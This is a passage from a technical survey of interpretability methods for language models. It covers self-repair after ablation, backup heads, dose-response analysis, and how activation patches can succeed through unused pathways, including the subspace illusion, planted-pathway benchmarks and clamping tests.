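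Later neurons can partly compensate for a removed head through a mechanism called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But which neurons respond most varies with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

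Rushing and Nanda also propose a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads in successive layers may be able to do the same task, such as copying a name. The earliest one does it and writes a signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal is missing, and a later head does the task instead.

In support of this, the backup name movers do copy names in some ordinary texts. They also started copying names in the name task when the researchers gave them the stream vector that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda, in an informal observation, saw no sign of repair for some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

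### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, later components already respond to a signal in proportion to its strength, and ablating the signal reveals this response rather than causing them to start compensating.

An ordinary ablation only compares the signal being present with it being removed, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict.

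Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on one statement and *a′* its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta=a'-a$, a dose λ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Any ablation that sets the activation to some value *v* therefore has a dose too:

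$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

The researchers then measured how much a later unit *r*, such as a neuron, supports the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. This contribution is negative if the unit works against the correct verdict. They propose that it follows a straight line:

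$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The term *own* is what the unit contributes from other sources, and γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the unit. A unit is called a relay if its γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on, and a counterweight if its γ is negative, meaning it opposes the signal.

In this example with invented numbers, a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. A later neuron has an own contribution of −0.2 and a γ of −0.8. The partner statement receives the mirror-image dose, as in the experiments.

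| Core activation on the true statement | Dose | Later neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (intact) | 1 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 (partner's value) | −1 | +0.6 |

In the intact model, the later neuron already reduces the margin for the correct verdict. This effect shrinks as the core's signal weakens. After a full swap, the core's signal points to the wrong verdict, so a neuron that counteracts it increases the margin for the correct one.

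Suppose an experimenter ablates the core instead. Replacing its activation with an average of 4.4 is a dose of 0.2, while setting it to zero is a dose of −2, beyond any value the core has on these two statements. Either way, the core now has the same activation on both statements, so it can't help distinguish them. The later neuron's contribution is then just its own −0.2. It has risen by 0.8 only because the neuron has lost the signal it was opposing, although the rise looks like compensation.

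### Evidence for the dose law

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that could read the core's output. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then repeated the experiment at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance in the new results, depending on the model, and were typically off by 9 per cent of a unit's range.

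This is good evidence against a switch-like response, which would stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough. It is weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because the new doses lay between the old ones and a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off.

The proportion of counterweights could also be quite different among a model's other components. All the units counted came from one task, and the researchers chose them because their output weights make words such as "true", "false" and "fake" more or less likely.

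A reliable slope does not imply much repair either. In Gemma, swapping the core moved the contribution of a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" from −2.1 to +1.1, a large change given that the model's whole verdict measures 9.5 on the same scale. In Llama, where the whole verdict measures 7.8, the contribution of the featured counterweight moved only from −0.10 to +0.04.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small's name task, using two of the name movers as the core. They didn't have to select heads themselves because previous work had already identified the ones that matter for this task. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

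Two of the other three heads had no measurable response. The third, L11H10, had a nonlinear response. It reads the core largely through L10H7, and its response became linear when the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the core.

### Backups and counterweights

The two accounts agree on anti-erasure: a neuron that subtracts part of what a head writes subtracts less when the head is ablated. The backup name movers are harder to classify, because they seem to take over the name movers' function.

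A head can have a negative slope and still add to the answer overall. If its own contribution is +0.3 and its γ is −0.1, it adds 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 when the core's signal is gone. The backups may work this way, since Gong and colleagues found that together they already added 0.57 to the correct answer before any ablation. The iterative inference hypothesis predicts the same behaviour, because a later head would do less of a task that an earlier head has already done. The slope alone doesn't show why a head responds this way.

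Among the ten later heads, those with steeper slopes tended to have query weights that read the name movers' output more strongly (rank correlation 0.82). Their key and value weights showed no such relationship. Queries determine where a head attends, so the name movers' output probably affects which name the later heads attend to.

A component that doesn't respond to the signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would be an exception to the dose law. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such components.

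Their account could also explain some of the noise. When they replaced the two core name movers' activations with averages, the dose fell outside the range −1 to 1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs with one head and 8 per cent with the other. A replacement drawn at random from true and false statements may change almost nothing or amount to a full swap. But a dose requires a matched pair of prompts, which ordinary text doesn't provide, so it remains unclear whether varying doses caused the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

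The studies appear to disagree about normalisation. Rushing and Nanda put its share at around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, whereas Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the change in three prominent counterweights to it. They also point out that normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't change a contribution's sign.

Removing a signal usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping it for another of similar size needn't, and this difference probably explains most of the gap. Ahmad and colleagues state that their estimate doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component's output.

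For comparison, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while freezing the normalisation factors at their intact values. The backups' effects still grew by about 80 per cent as much as they did without freezing. Normalisation therefore matters for ordinary ablations, but most of the backups' response in this circuit has other causes.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A perfect backup does nothing until the main component fails, so ablating the backup in the intact model has no effect, just like ablating an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head, even if the tests also use activations and gradients.

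Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads. If $z_A$ denotes the logits after ablating the set *A*, and $z_0$ the intact logits, the score of head *u* for the main set *S* is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_0-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the logits change, with more weight on words to which the intact model assigns high probability. Subtracting the intact effect keeps heads that always have a large effect from ranking high. The method requires no gradients or knowledge of the correct answer. Scoring every head took about six seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

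Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the remaining 141 heads. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
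| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |
| Growth after removing other heads instead | 0.40 |

The last row shows the results of removing other sets of three heads, chosen to disturb the model about as much as removing the name movers did. The backups did not stand out, so their growth depends on which heads are missing and isn't a general reaction to damage.

The eight highest-ranked heads also accounted for much of the repair. Freezing them at their intact outputs after removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backup heads. Freezing random sets of eight heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

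It is less clear that the method finds the same heads as earlier work. If it does, ablating the name movers and its top eight heads should do the same damage as ablating the name movers and the known backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart, not much closer than the 1.24 for random heads, although the models' full predictions matched considerably better.

The evidence beyond this circuit is positive but modest. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of head, the researchers compared each head's growth with its contribution to the repair, which they measured by freezing the head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12.

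They also tried the method on eight other models, looking for missing induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences. In all eight, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, and in five it also worked better than adding the model's next induction heads.

### When an ablation has little effect

Self-repair may not be a serious problem for someone who only wants to know which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their effects leaves them near the top of the ranking. The risk of missing a component is greater if it is borderline or if its removal is almost fully repaired.

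In such cases, the accounts recommend different checks and lead to different conclusions:

| Possible reason for the small effect | Check | If confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A later unit stopped opposing the component | See whether the unit works against the component's signal in the intact run | The net influence really is small, and the direct effect overstates it |
| A backup did the work instead | Remove the component, then look for heads whose ablation effects have grown | The component matters in ordinary runs, and the ablation understates it |
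| Normalisation scaled up the rest | Repeat the ablation with normalisation frozen | Part of the apparent repair is a side effect of the ablation |
| The dose was too weak | Compare the replacement with the activations on a matched pair of prompts | The ablation removed too little of the signal to test the component |

Several of these reasons can apply at once. In the name task, ablating the name movers weakens their signal, which reduces the opposition from L10H7, and it also increases the backups' contribution. To separate the two responses, an experimenter can ablate the name movers while freezing either L10H7 or the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The further drop in the logit difference shows how much the frozen heads' response had offset the ablation.

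## Patches that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism

A patch can change the answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts without showing that the model normally uses the patched information. The patch can put the model into a state that no text would produce. Later layers still compute an answer from that state, possibly through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. If that answer happens to be the predicted one, the result is a wrong-mechanism success.

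### How ordinary parts make an extraordinary whole

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with activations that have only two coordinates and fill a circle of radius *r*. An experimenter copies the first coordinate from a donor and keeps the recipient's second coordinate. Suppose that, measured from the centre, the donor lies at (*r*, 0) and the recipient at (0, *r*). The patched activation is then (*r*, *r*), and its distance from the centre is

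$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=\sqrt{2}\,r$$

This is about 41 per cent further out than any ordinary activation. Both coordinates have ordinary values, but no input produces them together.

The problem extends beyond circles. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every mixture of its own points. If a high value of one coordinate limits another, as in the circle, some mixtures will violate that limit.

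Grant and colleagues also measured how far real interventions move activations from their normal distribution. They tested adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features), and swapping a learned subspace. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from ordinary ones more than two sets of ordinary activations differed from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

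Copying a whole vector avoids the problem at the patched site, since a real text produced that vector. But the other positions still come from the recipient, so the model's overall state may be one that no text produces.

### Harmless and harmful differences

An off-distribution activation is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and the patch has added an unusual vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0. Then

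$$W(h+v)=Wh+Wv=Wh$$

and the rest of the model computes what it would have computed anyway. A difference can also be harmless if later layers read a value only coarsely. If they use only its sign, for example, changing it from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other values in the vector.

Grant and colleagues show how a patch can activate an unused pathway. Their small network has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is large enough. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three outputs is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of ordinary activation. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to a class B activation, which should turn it into a class A activation.

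| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both patched activations as A, as intended, but it does so for the first entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the first patch had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising an A.

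Grant and colleagues then move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two ordinary A activations. The sum falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the unusual state. This check is stricter than it looks, because that point is the exact midpoint, and a mixture of two ordinary activations doesn't have to behave like either one. The network doesn't classify this midpoint as an A either.

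Some side effects of a patch appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, along with a context value that favours C. With the first patched activation, the network switches from A to C once the context value exceeds 0.75. With ordinary activations, it switches only above 1.25. This change would not show up in tests that use only low context values.

Whether such a difference matters depends on the claim. A patch can control the output without working through the model's usual pathway, but then it doesn't show how the model normally computes the answer.

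### Learning which direction to swap

Experimenters often want to replace one fact at a site and leave everything else there unchanged. The model may store that fact along a direction involving many neurons, so experimenters have to find the direction first. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from the model's answers.

In the name task, GPT-2 Small answers "Mary" when the opening clause names Mary and John and the rest of the sentence repeats only John's name. One hypothesis is that the model stores whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and uses this to choose the other name. The donor is the same sentence with the opening names reversed. If the patch changes only the stored position, the model should treat Mary as the repeated name and answer "John".

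DAS multiplies the recipient's activation *h* and the donor's activation $h_d$ by a rotation matrix *Q*. It then copies the first *k* coordinates from the donor and rotates the result back:

$$h'=Q^{\top}\big[(I-D)\,Qh+D\,Qh_d\big]$$

Here *D* is a matrix that selects the first *k* coordinates. If *k* is 1, the patch changes the activation along a single direction *v* of length 1:

$$h'=h+\big(h_d\cdot v-h\cdot v\big)\,v$$

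Training adjusts *Q* to make the model give the predicted answers as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the trained *Q* on new pairs of prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

Because the training rewards only the right output, it doesn't distinguish a direction that the model normally uses from one that merely works.

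### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a direction can work although the model doesn't use it. It combines two directions that would each be useless alone:

- A disconnected direction *n*, which differs between the donor and the recipient but which later layers ignore.
- A dormant direction *m*, which later layers would respond to but which has the same value in both runs.

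Take both to have length 1 and to be perpendicular, and patch along their combination, $v=(n+m)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along *n* by some amount

$$\delta=(h_d-h)\cdot n$$

and don't differ along *m*, so their difference along *v* is $\delta/\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v=\frac{\delta}{2}\,n+\frac{\delta}{2}\,m$$

The *n* part has no effect on later layers, but the *m* part changes the output. The patch therefore affects the output through a change along *m* whose size depends on a difference in activations along *n*.

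Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to the output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
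| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the combined direction works as well as patching the third unit, which is the only one that carries the signal in an ordinary run. But the patch sets the second unit to 2, although that unit is 0 for every input in ordinary runs.

In GPT-2 Small, heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and the name movers in later layers read it. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a position direction among the MLP's neurons, and for another in the residual stream after layer 8.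 They then removed the part of the MLP direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, and the part of the residual stream direction that the name movers' queries don't read.

| What they patched at the last token | Average reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
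| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by almost half, but most of this effect depended on the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the preference. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream barely depended on its disconnected part, and this direction was similar to the one the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78).

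DAS could find an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. Because the effect doesn't require trained weights, it is poor evidence that the MLP learned to do this job during training.

Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion whenever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its activations vary with the message, including along disconnected directions. Its output weights can also write along almost any direction, including the one that carries the message. The conditions for the illusion are therefore usually met, whatever the MLP does. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream instead of in the MLP's activations, and running further experiments to check which components write and read it.

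The illusion may also explain an earlier finding that ROME, a method for editing facts, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. ROME changes one MLP's output weights so that a model gives a new answer, such as Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction, and these changes lost their effect without the disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores a fact.

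### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are probably common, but regard them as a property of distributed representations, not as illusions. Inputs vary in many ways that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

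They apply the removal test to the direction of the third unit in the copying network, which both sides accept as genuine. Part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because twice −0.4 plus 0.8 is zero. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so by this test the genuine direction also counts as an illusion.

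This calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching along the remaining direction, which means restoring the vector to length 1. The output then reaches the full 5. Wu and colleagues say that restoring the length would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The combined direction also passes this version of the test, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore doesn't show whether the test can separate genuine directions from misleading ones.

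The reply is stronger on the evidence from real models. Patching the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can reflect a very small change. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved. But the average logit difference in the name task is much larger, about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so nearly halving it is a real change even if the answer stays the same.

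They also object to the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only encode "return the donor's answer" and fail for any other fact. The test sentences in the name task, by contrast, used new names, objects and templates.

A deeper disagreement is about what counts as the model's real mechanism. The MLP could contain two directions that both carry the position but whose opposite effects cancel in ordinary runs. A patch along one of them would then reveal a real signal. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain signals that cancel almost exactly.

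The two groups agree about this MLP in practice. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, accuracy was 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. The label matters more when a patch succeeds often and nobody knows which components the model uses.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that the model stores each variable along straight directions. Some information may be stored in more complicated ways, so one might allow a more flexible map from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, success becomes meaningless. Any network that solves a task can then be matched perfectly with any algorithm for that task, under these assumptions:

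- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, an unlimited map can identify which input an activation came from and select an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to output the answer.

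The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one for the name task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm determines the order of the names, then chooses the answer. When the map was a flexible but reversible neural network, interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples reached 100 per cent in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

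They also tested the largest of these models at several stages of training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. High accuracy is therefore evidence about the model when the map is linear, but almost none when the most flexible map is used.

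Flexible maps don't always succeed in practice. On a simpler task, in which a small network compares pairs of vectors, no map did better than about 50 per cent for an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors. Further experiments suggest that the maps were too small.

Limiting the map to linear directions, as linear probes do, makes a meaningless match less likely but still possible, because the subspace illusion can occur with a single direction.

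### Planting pathways to get a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen solved this by planting hidden pathways in Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Their two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" *are*) and choosing a pronoun ("The king from Paris said that" *he*).

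Each planted unit measures how far the input to a later MLP extends along some direction *u*:

$$a=\max(0,\;u\cdot x-b)$$

The threshold *b* is slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on all of these prompts and leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but a patch that pushes $u\cdot x$ above *b* activates it. A successful patch is a wrong-mechanism success if it no longer gives the predicted answer once the researchers switch off the planted units.

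They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, patched site and pathway type. The interventions included whole-vector patches, average differences and DAS directions, and many were deliberately exaggerated. The researchers then scored different tests for telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A test's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of scores across all models and tasks.

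| Where the planted units write | Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | Clamping later neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the residual stream | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Into one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Into 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 |
| Into 128 existing neurons, each kept within its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 |

Measuring how unusual the patched activation looks failed to identify wrong-mechanism successes. On the pronoun task, the score for distance was below 0.5 for every model and pathway, so these successes lay closer to ordinary activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change is enough to activate a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the usual mechanism often takes a larger one.

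Other measures of distance at the patched site were inconsistent. Grant and colleagues had proposed a more direct check, which adds the unusual part of a patched activation to other ordinary activations and measures any change in the output. In the benchmark, its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

These results count against a check in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The check flags a patch as harmful if it moves the activation far from ordinary activations and has a large effect. It could miss a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism but stays close to ordinary activations, and it could flag a patch that succeeds through the right mechanism but moves far from them. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation.

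### The clamping test

The test that did best looks at later neurons instead of the patched site. Liu and Chen call it Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group them by answer. For each MLP neuron after the patched layer, record its normal range at the last token, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile, separately for each answer.
2. Apply the patch and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
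3. Run the same patch again, but force each of those neurons to stay within its normal range for that answer. Work through the layers in order, so that later neurons respond to the corrected values.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference has disappeared, as a fraction of its typical size in ordinary runs:

$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of }|\mathrm{LD}|\text{ in ordinary runs}}$$

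Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch gives *are* a logit 3 higher than *is*, while the typical difference in ordinary runs is 4. In the patched run, one later neuron has the value 6, but it stays between 0 and 1.2 in ordinary runs where the model answers *are*. Clamping that neuron to 1.2 lowers the difference to −1. The HPC is therefore (3 − (−1))/4 = 1, meaning the abnormal activity's contribution is as large as the typical difference. A patch whose unusual part has no effect on later neurons has an HPC of zero.

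The first three types of pathway score high partly by construction, because they drive individual neurons outside their normal ranges, which is what the test detects. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a sanity check. The pathway that keeps all 128 neurons within their normal ranges is harder to detect, because only the combination is unusual. On that pathway, clamping scored no higher than 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2, it scored 0.94 on verbs but was near chance on pronouns (0.54).

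A variant of the test adjusts the combination of values before clamping, by replacing each later layer's activity with the closest fit based on the 30 most similar ordinary activations with the same answer. This raised the scores for the hard case to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen. On Qwen's pronoun task, the score was 0.48, no better than chance.

Individual scores can also vary with the hardware, so averages over many configurations are more reliable. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of successes through the wrong mechanism fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

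### Searches that find the hidden pathway

The benchmark also supports the concern behind the subspace illusion. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the first three types of pathway. In 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successful patches, depending on the model and pathway, the planted units supplied more than half of the final preference. The model's own mechanism was available, but training usually led DAS to use the planted one.

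On the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2. It was larger in bigger models, reaching 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. The risk therefore depends on how strong the hidden pathway is relative to the genuine signal.

The researchers also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which the activations vary most. On the pronoun task it still succeeded in 8 to 26 per cent of cases, again mostly through planted pathways. An experimenter might have reported these successes as evidence of an additional representation.

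### What the test found in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the original models too, adding the name task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted successful patches with an HPC above 1, meaning that abnormal activity contributed more than a typical preference.

For whole-vector patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8 per cent in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen. In Pythia-6.9B, even restricted DAS had no successes above the threshold, out of 2,232 across the three tasks, when only the ordinary DAS direction and the single most variable direction were excluded. The genuine signal probably extends beyond those two directions.

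Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of the 154 successes of this restricted search (about 32 per cent) exceeded the threshold. With the four most variable directions excluded, 47 of 155 (30 per cent) did. On the pronoun task, 12 to 14 per cent did. All these cases occurred at the last token, where no whole-vector patch exceeded the threshold. In these cases, the patch had driven normally active neurons outside their ranges.

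Liu and Chen call these only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes. Without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm which mechanism produced the answer. Clamping is also an intervention, so self-repair can distort its result.

The low rates for ordinary methods don't show that wrong mechanisms are rare, because the test can miss them. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that drove individual neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that kept every neuron within its range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss pathways that run through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, it checked only every second layer.

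### Keeping patched states closer to ordinary ones

Instead of detecting bad patches afterwards, researchers can train the search to avoid unusual activations. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss for this. Suppose a patch is meant to set one variable to the donor's value and leave another at the recipient's. The researchers collect ordinary activations from inputs that really have this combination of values, and average them to get a target, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. The loss penalises the patched activation *h′* for differing from the target in distance or direction:

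$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert h'-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(h',h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

They added this loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual training objective of a version of DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Small values of this weight brought the patched activations closer to the ordinary ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy.

A modified version applies the loss only to the directions that the search is learning to swap. In a small artificial network with ten classes, replacing the usual objective entirely with this loss reduced the distance between patched and ordinary activations along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The learned directions also transferred better to classes that the search had not seen. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73 per cent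 of the variation in how well the directions transferred. But the runs also differed in their training objective, so the smaller distance may not have caused the improvement.

The method needs inputs with the right combination of values, which are not always available. It also reduces harmless differences along with harmful ones. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The benchmark's results for site distances support this.

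Liu and Chen instead tried a penalty on later layers, which discourages MLP activity that differs from that in ordinary runs with the intended answer. They tested it only in GPT-2. On the pronoun task with the first three types of pathway, it cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted units from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent, so DAS was now mostly finding the model's own mechanism. The restricted search succeeded less often with the penalty, and 92–100 per cent of its remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways.
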